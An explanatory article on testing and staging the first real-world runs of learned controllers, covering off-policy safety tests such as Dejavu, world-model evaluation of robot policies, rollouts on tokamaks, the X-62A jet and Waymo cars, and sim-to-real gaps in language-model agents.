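On each trip the cart takes either a quiet aisle or a busy one, and the baseline chooses between them partly at random. In 1,000 trips it took the busy aisle 100 times and had 10 near misses there, each with a cost of 1. It had 9 near misses on the other 900 trips, so its average cost was 0.019. The candidate would take the busy aisle 30 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, so each busy-aisle record gets a weight of 3, and each quiet-aisle record a weight of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. The weighted average estimates the candidate's cost without running it, and comes to 0.037, almost twice the baseline's.

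When a trip involves a sequence of actions, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the actions so far. If π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s, the candidate's expected cost is

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}})=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_t\, c_t\Big],\qquad w_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_i\mid s_i)} .$$

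The average is over trips made by the baseline, and γ discounts later costs, as in the simulation lemma. The formula has no terms for friction, sensors or people, because they change the probability of a given trip by the same factor under both policies and so cancel out of the ratio. The records come from the real warehouse, and the estimate needs no simulator.

The trouble comes from multiplying the ratios. If a record contains 20 actions in a row with a weight of 3, its total weight is 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion. The baseline would produce such a record once in 10<sup>20</sup> trips, so the team will almost certainly never see one, and if it did, that record would outweigh all the others. Even without such an extreme record, a few records with large weights largely determine the average if the two policies differ in this way at each of 20 steps. A typical record then contains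 two of the rarer actions and has a weight of about 0.1. By a common rule of thumb, the team would need about 1,560 of the baseline's records to learn as much as it would from one run of the candidate.

The baseline also has to behave somewhat randomly. If it never takes some action, the records contain no evidence of what that action leads to, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Many conventional controllers always respond to the same situation in the same way. A team could use one as the baseline only by adding random variation to its actions, which carries its own risk.

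### From an estimate to a test

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) puts a confidence bound on such estimates. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, published by the same researchers later that year, turns the bound into a deployment test. The user chooses a minimum level of performance and an acceptable chance of error, δ. The algorithm either proposes a new policy or reports that it found none, and the chance that it proposes a policy below the minimum is at most δ.

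The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to pick a single candidate and the rest to test it. If it tested two candidates on the same records and accepted any that passed, the chance of a wrong acceptance could be as high as 2δ.

The strictest version of the test assumes nothing about how the weighted results are distributed, so it needs a lot of data. On Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, it accepted an improvement after 900 recorded episodes, or 400 with a more careful search for the candidate policy. Approximate versions needed as few as 50. Thomas and colleagues call these "semi-safe" because they rely on an assumption that is reasonable but false. In their experiments, which included marketing data from a large company, fewer than 0.6 percent of runs ended in a wrong acceptance, although δ was set to allow 5 percent.

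This guarantee weakens as a team keeps updating its policy. The original paper put the chance of approving at least one bad policy in k updates at no more than 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. If δ is 5 percent, the bound reaches 100 percent after 20 updates and no longer limits the risk.

The test also tends to reject candidates that differ a lot from the baseline, because their weights vary widely. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reduced this problem by combining the weighted records with an approximate model of the task.

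### A guarantee for every later update

Tangri and Calliess wanted one guarantee to cover every policy a team ever deploys. Their method, Dejavu, trains a candidate policy in a simulator, starting from the current baseline and penalizing differences from it, and then freezes the candidate. Meanwhile, the baseline keeps running in the target environment, and Dejavu uses data from those runs to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost. If the bound is within the cost limit, the candidate becomes the new baseline. If not, the baseline stays and Dejavu trains another candidate.

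For each recorded episode of H steps, Dejavu calculates

$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\,\min(w_t,\,w_{\max})\,c_t .$$

The cap w<sub>max</sub> stops a single record from dominating the result. In the experiments it was about 2.7.

The bound comes from an imaginary bet against the claim that the candidate is unsafe. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, gains a little from each record in which X is below the limit, and loses when X is above it. Dividing both X and the limit by the largest value that X could take gives two numbers between 0 and 1, Y and m. After n records, the bettor has

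$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big),$$

where λ<sub>n</sub> is the stake, which the bettor has to fix before seeing the record. If the candidate's true expected cost is at or above the limit, the game is fair at best. Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is at most α. With α at 0.02, a bettor who reaches 50 units therefore has strong evidence that the candidate is safe.

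Dejavu's bound holds simultaneously for every number of records, so a team can check it after each new record and stop as soon as the candidate passes. If the team did this with an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval, it would be wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

To find the upper bound U<sub>n</sub>, Dejavu repeats the bet for different values of m and finds the lowest cost that the records rule out. The promotion rule is

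$$U_n+\frac{\gamma^H c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ d ,$$

where d is the cost limit and the fraction is the most that costs after step H could add. With 1,000-step episodes, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a γ of 0.99, that allowance is only 0.004.

Dejavu takes each test's α from a lifetime budget. It releases half the budget at the start, then a sixth after the first promotion, a twelfth after the second, a twentieth after the third and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1. With the 7.5 percent budget that Tangri and Calliess used, the first three releases are 3.75, 1.25 and 0.625 percent.

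On its own, this would make later tests so strict that hardly any candidate could pass. Dejavu avoids this by passing the α of each successful test to the next. It can do so because a test that promotes a safe candidate uses none of the budget, and once an unsafe candidate has been promoted, the guarantee has already failed and further mistakes can't make it fail again. In an unbroken run of promotions, α therefore levels off at about 4.8 percent. Dejavu also holds back part of each release for use after a refusal, when it tests the next candidate on the same records and adds new ones if necessary.

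### Why a bad simulator costs data

The simulator affects which candidates reach the test but not the test itself, so a bad simulator cannot make an unsafe candidate more likely to pass. A bad simulator does tend to produce candidates whose real cost is close to the limit, and these need more records. The table applies Tangri and Calliess's formulas to the first test in one of their benchmarks, which had a cost limit of 5 and an α of 1.9 percent. It assumes no weight exceeds the cap.

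| Candidate's real expected cost | Recorded episodes it needs to pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 430 |
| 2.5 | At least 850 on average |
| 4 | At least 2,100 on average |
| More than 5 | Passes only by error, with a chance of at most 1.9% |

Dejavu collected at most 1,024 new episodes per test, so it would usually have refused the candidate with a cost of 4, even though that candidate was safe. Refusing a safe candidate wastes data but doesn't harm anyone.

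Even a candidate that never incurs any cost needs 430 episodes of 1,000 steps to pass, or about 12 hours of work for a cart that acts ten times a second. If the team ran that candidate directly and applied the same bet to the candidate's own results, about 150 episodes would be enough. The other 280 are needed because the candidate stays switched off until it passes.

### Results on three benchmarks

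Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu entirely in simulation, using a second simulator to stand in for reality. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a two-legged robot earns reward for running but incurs a penalty whenever it goes faster than 3.21 metres per second. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a goal among 16 hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. They deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. For example, the "real" half-cheetah's motors responded 10 to 30 percent more strongly than the simulated ones. They ran each method with 20 random seeds.

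| Method | How it learned | Kept to the cost limit? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Directly in the target environment | Often not | Highest |
| SPiDR | In simulation, with a penalty where simulators disagree | Yes | Lower than Dejavu |
| High-confidence policy improvement | From the baseline's records | Yes | Hardly improved |
| Dejavu | In simulation, with a test on the baseline's records | Yes, within its permitted error rate | Highest of the safe methods |

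Dejavu didn't need the tuning that SPiDR's penalty needed, but it used an average of 9.6 million steps of real operation on HalfCheetahVelocity. At ten steps a second, that would take 11 days without a break.

Dejavu's permitted error rate was 10 percent over its lifetime, made up of the 7.5 percent budget and 2.5 percent for the chance that the original baseline was unsafe. Twenty seeds can only roughly check whether it stayed within that rate. The benchmarks also broke the proof's assumption that no weight exceeds the cap. The proof needs this assumption because capping a weight lowers the estimated cost, which makes a candidate look safer than it is. The cap removed an average of 20 percent of the total weight on HalfCheetahVelocity, 8 percent on PointGoal and 2 percent on IcyLake. If a 20 percent loss applied at every step and always fell on the costliest outcomes, the estimate could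 miss a cost of 20, four times the limit. The measured costs show no sign of such a large error, but the evidence that these runs were safe comes more from those measurements than from the theorem.

### What the test leaves open

A team can use Dejavu to approve only small policy changes at a time. Suppose the baseline takes some action on 10 percent of steps. If the candidate would take it on 10.5 percent, then after 1,000 steps about two thirds of the records have a weight between 0.5 and 1.5, well under the cap. But if the candidate would take it on 12 percent, the cap removes about half the total weight by the end of the episode. The team can still move a long way from its original policy, but only through many small updates, each with its own test.

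The method also needs a safe policy to start from. Tangri and Calliess allow a baseline that is safe by construction, but in all three benchmarks they established its safety by running it in the target environment. On HalfCheetahVelocity and PointGoal, this first baseline was a policy trained in simulation, under a cost limit about a tenth as high as the real one. They ran it in the target environment for 256 episodes before they could call it safe, and Dejavu did not protect those episodes. If no policy has ever worked in a building, this test cannot protect the first robot to enter it, which has to rely on cautious training, force caps and filters.

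Tangri and Calliess also assume that episodes are independent and that the environment doesn't change. Many machines run continuously without being reset, and their parts wear out. If the cart's records all come from a dry summer, a pass is little evidence that the policy is safe on wet floors in winter. Thomas and colleagues made a similar assumption and warned that their guarantees become approximate when it fails.

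### Predicting failures without records

A robot that is new to a building has no records to reweight, but its team can test the policy in a simulated copy of the building or in a world model, which learns to predict the robot's observations. Researchers usually check such a test by running several policies both in the simulation or world model and on a real robot, then comparing the success rates. They summarize the agreement with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the pairs of success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if the two sets of rates have no linear relationship.

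In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted Veo 2, a video-generating model, to predict how well a policy would control a two-armed robot. The model starts with images from the robot's four cameras and generates what the cameras would show as the robot carries out the policy's commands. The policy then responds to the generated images. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

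The team also changed the scenes by adding a colored cloth, small or large soft toys, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. For the best policy, predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86 across these changes, though this figure is based on only a few points. The model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce success the most.

The team's search for dangerous behavior is more relevant to a first run. In one generated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was nearby, and its gripper touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things. A video model can therefore reveal some dangers before anyone is exposed to them, but this experiment doesn't show how many it misses. The generated episodes lasted only eight seconds,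 and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something.

Other studies report even higher correlations. A world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) predicted the success rates of six policies over 540 evaluations, with a correlation of 0.983. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites 0.989 for another world model. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.897 even with soft objects, which are hard to simulate.

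A high correlation helps a team choose the best of several policies, but the predicted failure rate can still be wrong. In *SimFoundry* (2026), three policies stacked dishes successfully in 100, 100 and 40 percent of real attempts, but in 34, 64 and 0 percent of simulated ones. The correlation was still 0.88. The reconstructed scenes in *DREAM* (2026) gave correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but success rates that were mostly 7 to 14 points too low.

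In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 points, which is the more dangerous error. Among matched pairs of episodes, 57 succeeded in simulation and failed on the real robot, while 10 did the reverse. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, mainly because the real bin was much lighter and moved too easily. Without some real results, a team can't tell whether its own simulator is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

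### World models that expect success

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, examined how well seven world models predict failures. In their main tests, a conventional simulator stood in for reality. Success rates from two runs of that simulator had a correlation of 0.94, while the best world model's success rates had a correlation of only 0.60 with the simulator's. They also built 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy did much worse in one than in the other. In 95 percent of comparisons, the world models underestimated the difference. For example, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. A robot is likely to meet small changes like this on its first run.

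A likely cause is that the models are trained on too few failures. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave one model 484 sequences of actions that had failed in a simulator, and it predicted success for about 80 percent of them. *MiraBench* (2026) had already found that such models predict success too often. Further training that included failed attempts reduced the figure to 30 percent, though it ranged up to 43 percent in repeated training runs. The model also wrongly predicted failure for 38 percent of successful sequences, up from 31 percent. For a physical arm moving a cup, the same kind of training cut the number of failures that looked like successes in the model's predictions from 27 in 30 to 10 in 30.

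A few real trials can correct a simulator's errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, paired each real trial with a simulated copy and measured the average difference. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70 percent of 60 real trials, 80 percent of their simulated copies and 78 percent of 700 further simulations. Subtracting the 10-point difference from 78 gives an estimate of 68 percent. As with Dejavu, the confidence interval is valid however bad the simulator is, but a better simulator makes it narrower. The method needed 20 to 25 percent fewer real trials when the matched trials had correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, but no fewer when the correlation was −0.05. It still requires running the policy on the real robot, so it reduces the number of risky trials without making the first one safer.

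### What supervised trials can prove

Suppose a team supervises 100 trials of a new policy and sees no failures. If the policy's true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)<sup>100</sup>. At a failure rate of 3 percent, that chance is just under 5 percent. The team can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 percent, but it can't rule out 2 percent. With n trials and no failures, the 95 percent upper limit is roughly 3/n.

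| Trials, all without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Badithela and colleagues note that most robotics studies report only 20 to 40 real trials. With no failures in 100 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 percent, and one failure would raise it to 4.7 percent. Even if a robot completed 3,000 trials without a failure, it could still fail once a day when handing over 1,000 objects a day.

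Checking a cost limit can take more trials. Suppose an episode can cost up to 1,000 and the limit on the average is 25. After 100 trials without any cost, the average cost could still be 30. The team would need 119 such trials to be 95 percent confident that the policy met the limit.

These calculations treat the trials as independent. If a team tests ten objects ten times each, and success depends almost entirely on the object, it effectively has ten trials, and the upper limit is 26 percent instead of 3. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. One of the policies that Badithela and colleagues studied did well when objects started in any of three positions but worse when they started in a fourth, which trials from the first three would not have revealed.

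The trials are also first runs, so a policy that fails 3 percent of the time will cause an average of three accidents in 100 trials unless the team uses dummies, props or soft objects in place of people and fragile things. Those substitutes change the conditions, so the team then has to argue that the policy would behave the same way with a real hand as it did with the dummy's.

The count of successful trials has to restart whenever the policy changes. If a robot fails on trial 60 and the team retrains it, the 59 earlier successes came from the old policy. Testing more policies also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If a team puts ten policies through 100 trials each, and each has a true failure rate of 3 percent, the chance that at least one finishes without a failure is about 39 percent.

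## How are first runs of learned controllers staged in practice?

Tests before deployment can't rule out every failure, so engineers usually limit the first run as well. They run a new controller briefly or in easy conditions, keep a backup ready to take over, and relax the limits as results come in. Fusion researchers, the US Air Force and the driverless-car company Waymo have published accounts of doing this on machines where a mistake can be expensive or fatal.

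### One second inside a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. If control fails, the plasma can collapse suddenly. This collapse, called a disruption, can damage the machine. The Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV) in Lausanne is a research machine with a vessel 1.5 metres high, and its experiments last one or two seconds.

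Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to run all 19 magnetic control coils of the TCV tokamak. The network read 92 sensor values and set a voltage for each coil 10,000 times a second. They trained it entirely in simulation, usually for one to three days, on 5,000 parallel copies of the simulator. They varied the plasma pressure, resistivity and current profile between episodes, within ranges estimated from past experiments. They then froze the policy, switched off the random variation it had used to explore, and ran it on the real machine.

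The researchers kept the policy away from conditions they knew the simulator represented badly, using a method they call "learned-region avoidance". They lowered the reward in undesirable conditions, and in some cases ended the episode with a large negative reward. The policy learned to respect limits on the coil currents in the same way.

A real power supply could get stuck at zero if the policy commanded too little voltage when the current in a coil changed direction. The researchers discouraged currents near zero in training, and the policy learned to raise the voltage whenever it reversed a current. Unlike SPiDR's penalty, learned-region avoidance works even when every copy of a simulator shares the same flaw, but engineers have to know about the flaw beforehand.

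On the machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and held it steady. The learned policy took over at a preset time, 87 milliseconds into one experiment. It raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 centimetres and returned it to its starting condition for a safe shutdown. The typical error was 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's shape and 0.62 kiloamperes in its current, well within the researchers' aims of 2 centimetres and 5 kiloamperes. Before an experiment with extra heating, the researchers ran the same controller without it.

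No person could have stepped in during these runs. The most unstable plasma in the study had a growth rate of 1,400 per second, so a small displacement would grow about a thousandfold in 5 milliseconds if nothing corrected it. Degrave and colleagues warn that their policies may cause disruptions despite being trained to avoid the conditions that lead to them. For a tokamak that can't tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a separate layer of protection, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock, which shuts the machine down automatically. They don't describe TCV's own protection system, so we can't tell from their paper what would have limited the damage if the policy had failed.

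### Later runs on TCV and other tokamaks

A follow-up study on TCV did report a failure. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, trained a policy to bring two points in the magnetic field close together. It reduced the distance between them from 34 centimetres to 6.7, but the plasma began to oscillate and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. Before it lost control, the policy had positioned the two points about twice as accurately as an earlier policy. Its accuracy score covers only that period, so the policy would look like a clear improvement if judged by the score alone.

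In another test by Tracey and colleagues, an improvement in simulation did not carry over to the real machine. Changing the reward cut the error in the plasma's shape from 0.35 to 0.18 centimetres in simulation. On the real machine, the error was 0.86 centimetres with the new reward and 0.70 without it. They suspect that the real plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the range used in training.

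*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that widened the limits step by step at DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. The team tried its controller at the end of discharges (single runs of the machine) so that it would not interfere with other scientists' experiments. In the first test, a conventional stabiliser kept running and added its own commands to the policy's. In the next discharge, the team extended the policy's time in control from 0.5 to 3 seconds, longer than its training episodes, and switched the stabiliser off partway through.

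Switching it off made no visible difference, but the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall over the discharge. The heating was stronger than in the reference case, and the policy used 15 percent less total coil current. A controller can therefore look stable while its safety margin shrinks. Subbotin and colleagues changed how they simulated heat and pressure in training, and the next controllers kept the plasma's edge within about 1.5 centimetres of its target.

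In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) let a learned policy take over on the Chinese machine for a preset period, after which conventional control resumed. The policy kept the plasma stable during these periods in more than ten discharges. In one discharge, the plasma current began to fall halfway through the 200-millisecond period. This changed how the plasma responded to the coils, and it drifted and oscillated more. Conventional control resumed because the preset period ended, not because anything had detected a problem.

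Ten periods of 200 milliseconds would give only two seconds of control. Disruptions are also common on EXL-50U under conventional control, with 95 in a recent series of 251 discharges. Its operators can therefore accept a risk that would be unreasonable on a machine where one disruption could do serious damage.

Other teams have also waited for a calm phase before handing control to a learned controller. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), researchers switched on a learned controller at DIII-D 1.5 seconds into a discharge, after the plasma current had finished rising. It responded sensibly when its targets changed but consistently missed them by a little.

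In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to plan how to shut a plasma down, then programmed the finished plan into the TCV tokamak's control system by hand. The learned policy never controlled the plasma live. They consider this more suitable for safety-critical tokamaks than letting a learned policy act in real time, and it lets people inspect the plan before it runs.

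Their simulator was a model trained on 311 past shutdowns, only five of them in the high-performance conditions they cared about. The first plan reached its goal before the plasma disrupted, but the plasma followed the planned shape poorly. The researchers traced this to an old software fault and used two discharges to fix it. The next discharge disrupted because the plan was too sensitive to small errors in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall. They added such errors to training, and the remaining five shutdowns succeeded. The last two started from a current about 20 percent higher, for which TCV had no shutdown data, and the researchers wrote down their predictions beforehand.

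Even a 20 percent step can matter a great deal in a tokamak. Wang and colleagues note that raising the current by about 15 percent on the Joint European Torus, a much larger machine, increased the share of discharges that disrupted from roughly 20 to 50 percent. A rule that always widens the limits by the same percentage could therefore be safe several times in a row and then fail badly.

Simulation can help a team choose the first step. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) tested a controller for the Chinese tokamak EAST on 1,024 simulated scenarios. It formed the required plasma configuration in every scenario with a target current of 200 to 250 kiloamperes, but in only 59 percent of those with a target of 300 to 350. A team planning a real first run could start with the lower currents. The researchers believe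 that some of the failed targets may be impossible for any controller.

### A fighter jet with a pilot on board

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. Three companies and a university laboratory developed software agents that could fly dogfights (close-range air combat) under a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The agents first flew in simulators, where one defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in 2020. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes their first flights in the X-62A, in December 2022.

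Two safeguards were in place to keep the software from crashing the aircraft. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent independently. The aircraft also has a system of "safety trips", which monitors more than 200 limits to keep it within a safe operating range, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. Engineers had proved this system in the late 1990s, and the Air Force left it unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft to carry machine-learning software. The trips were therefore independent of the simulators used to train the agents, unlike a safety filter that learns from the same simulator as the policy. Calspan, a contractor on the project, says the test software runs alongside the original flight control computer and does not replace it.

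The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, some of them for its own program on longer-range combat. The opponents were simulated, but the agents had to stay inside real airspace boundaries. DARPA's program manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulations, which he did not describe.

DARPA had planned to try the agents on smaller aircraft first. Hefron said that the X-62A let the program skip this stage and save a year or more. Strong protection can reasonably replace a stage of testing, but more then depends on that protection working.

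In 2023, the agents flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, aircraft on a collision course would have met in about 1.1 seconds from that distance. A safety pilot can't do much in that time, so the order of the manoeuvres and the automatic limits had to provide much of the protection.

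The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. AFRL says its engineers could update an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours. It says they also used the data to improve their aircraft models, so each flight could make the next simulation more accurate. But flights made before a substantial change did not test the changed software, so the 21 flights are weaker evidence about the final version than 21 flights of that version would be.

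Kohler says that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the earlier flights or any interventions by the automatic safety trips. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* describes a later Air Force test series in which the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights.

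### A driverless car in a new city

When a driverless car enters a new city, its software has already learned from real roads elsewhere, not only from simulation, and it works together with maps and conventional code. The move is a transfer between real environments, but it still involves a first run.

Waymo begins with people at the wheel. In Chicago, for example, it started with mapping and manual driving. The software then drives with a trained operator in the car. SanDiegoVille (2025), a local news site, reported that supervised tests in San Diego began in early 2025. About a year and a half later, Quartz (2026) reported that San Diego was one of four new cities where the cars were driving without an operator, although the public could not yet ride in them.

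Waymo widens the group of passengers gradually after it removes the operator. In November 2025, Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced driverless operation in Miami, with Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to follow over the next few weeks. Only employees could ride at first, according to The Robot Report. In Dallas, the service opened to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone that summer, after nearly 150,000 riders (Waymo, 2026). This order doesn't protect pedestrians and other drivers, who share the road with the car from its first driverless trip.

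Waymo also returns to an earlier stage when the vehicle or climate changes. CleanTechnica (2026) reported that Waymo started with a specialist on board again when it put its software into a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Even on streets where the software has already driven, a new car's cameras and brakes can differ from the old one's. To prepare for snow in Denver, Waymo first drove on winter roads in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York.

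The company also holds a formal safety review before deploying its software on public roads, and it has published the review criteria. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 270 million autonomous miles and 93 percent fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians. A bad start in a new city might not show in that average. If the first 10,000 miles in a city were ten times as dangerous as usual, they would raise the crash rate over 270 million miles by only about 0.03 percent.

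### Closed lanes on familiar freeways

Waymo's clearest trouble with unfamiliar conditions in 2026 came from temporary road changes. In June, it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to correct their software. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* says that cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) counted this as the company's fourth safety recall in 28 months.

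The problem persisted into November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to the DMV's account, as summarised in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

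Days later, Waymo filed two new recalls with the federal road-safety regulator, as Chen (2026) also reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. One dealt with closed freeway lanes and the other with intersections where a person directs traffic. Cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, while another report gives 3,871. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy.

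Burlingame is just south of San Francisco, one of Waymo's most established markets. A city-by-city rollout offers little protection here, because roadworks can make a familiar freeway unfamiliar overnight, long after the operator has left the car. The ban narrowed the fleet's operating range again, but only after several cars had entered closed zones. A run-time rule that kept cars off any freeway with a reported closure could have taken effect earlier, if the reports reached the cars in time.

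### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Tokamaks | X-62A | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited operating range | A preset period, after a conventional controller has formed the plasma | Airspace boundaries, and simulated opponents before real ones | One mapped city at a time |
| Human override | Too slow to help during a run | Safety pilots who can disengage the agent | An operator in the car, until the driverless stage |
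| Independent protection | A conventional stabiliser in the first DIII-D test, and a timed return to conventional control on EXL-50U | Automatic monitoring of more than 200 limits | Regulators can suspend operation, but usually after incidents |
| Rule for moving to the next stage | At DIII-D, a longer run after a successful short one | Defensive manoeuvres before attacks | A safety review against published criteria |

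Fusion researchers mainly limited how long the policy was in control, the Air Force limited what the policy could attempt, and Waymo limited where the cars drove and who rode in them. A time limit suits a plasma experiment because the machine can end the run within seconds anyway. It would do little to make a car safer, because a car can hit someone in its first minute of driving.

The rule for when to move to the next step is the least developed safeguard in the published accounts of the tokamak and aircraft tests. The accounts describe the order of the steps but not what result would have made the team stop or go back. Without such a rule, a team under pressure to make progress can explain away a worrying result, such as a plasma that moved towards the wall.

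### What the published record leaves out

Successful first runs are more likely to be published than aborted ones, which can make learned controllers look safer than they are. Suppose half of all first runs fail, and teams publish every success but only one failure in ten. Out of 100 first runs, readers would see 50 successes and 5 failures, an apparent failure rate of 9 percent. Nobody knows the real proportions, so published successes can show that a safe first run is possible, but not how often to expect one.

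Even published results may leave out the riskiest moments of a run. Subbotin and colleagues calculated their accuracy statistics from the last 100 milliseconds of each run, after the policy had taken over and settled. Xing and colleagues compared their policy with conventional control over seven discharges, using only the 100 milliseconds before the plasma current began to fall. These are sensible choices for comparing accuracy, but assessing safety requires data from the whole run, including the handover.

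Safeguards also make a successful run harder to interpret. When DIII-D's stabiliser was adding its own commands, the policy, the stabiliser or both could have been keeping the plasma steady. Subbotin and colleagues could separate the two effects only by switching the stabiliser off. Switching off a safeguard would be reckless in a car or an aircraft, where it is better to record every time one intervenes. For Waymo, the most useful figure would be how often operators took over during the first weeks in each new city.

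One advantage of public roads as a source of evidence is that failures are hard to hide. Passengers film them, and regulators can demand recalls. Outsiders may never learn of a failed test in a laboratory or on a military airfield unless the team publishes it. Wang and colleagues published the results of all nine of their discharges, including the failures. They advise caution about statistics from so few discharges, but other teams can see what went wrong before the method worked.

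## Do language-model agents face the same problem?

A language-model agent does a task by calling tools, programs that can search the web, run code, send an email or pay a bill. The policy is a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. It observes text, such as the user's request and the results of earlier calls, and its action is the next call. Developers train and test these agents largely on simulated websites, on mock services that return invented data, and in sandboxes, which are computers isolated from outside systems. An agent that deletes the wrong customer account in one of these test settings harms nobody. A company later connects the same model, usually with its weights frozen, to a real inbox or customer database.

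Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that these agents face the same sim-to-real gap that roboticists already know, and that agent researchers are rediscovering it piece by piece. They sort the gap's causes by the parts of a Markov decision process.

| Gap | Example for a robot | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A depth camera leaves holes where there is glass | A user writes in Chinese to an agent tested in English |
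| Action | A motor responds late | Several tools have the same name or nearly the same function |
| Transition | The floor is more slippery than in training | A service times out or returns half a record |
| Reward | The simulator does not count a pinched finger | Training rewarded correct answers and ignored a tool's fees |

These mismatches do harm when the agent has the authority to act on its mistake. Suppose a payment service takes the money but times out before confirming. If an error from the mock service used in training always meant that no money had been taken, the agent will try again and pay twice.

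### Errors in another language

Liu and colleagues illustrate the observation gap with results from Luo and colleagues, who gave models instructions in several languages while the tools still expected English values. The table shows the share of errors.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
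| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but copied a value into the call in the user's language. If a weather service recognises only "Beijing", a call that gives the city's name in Chinese characters fails.

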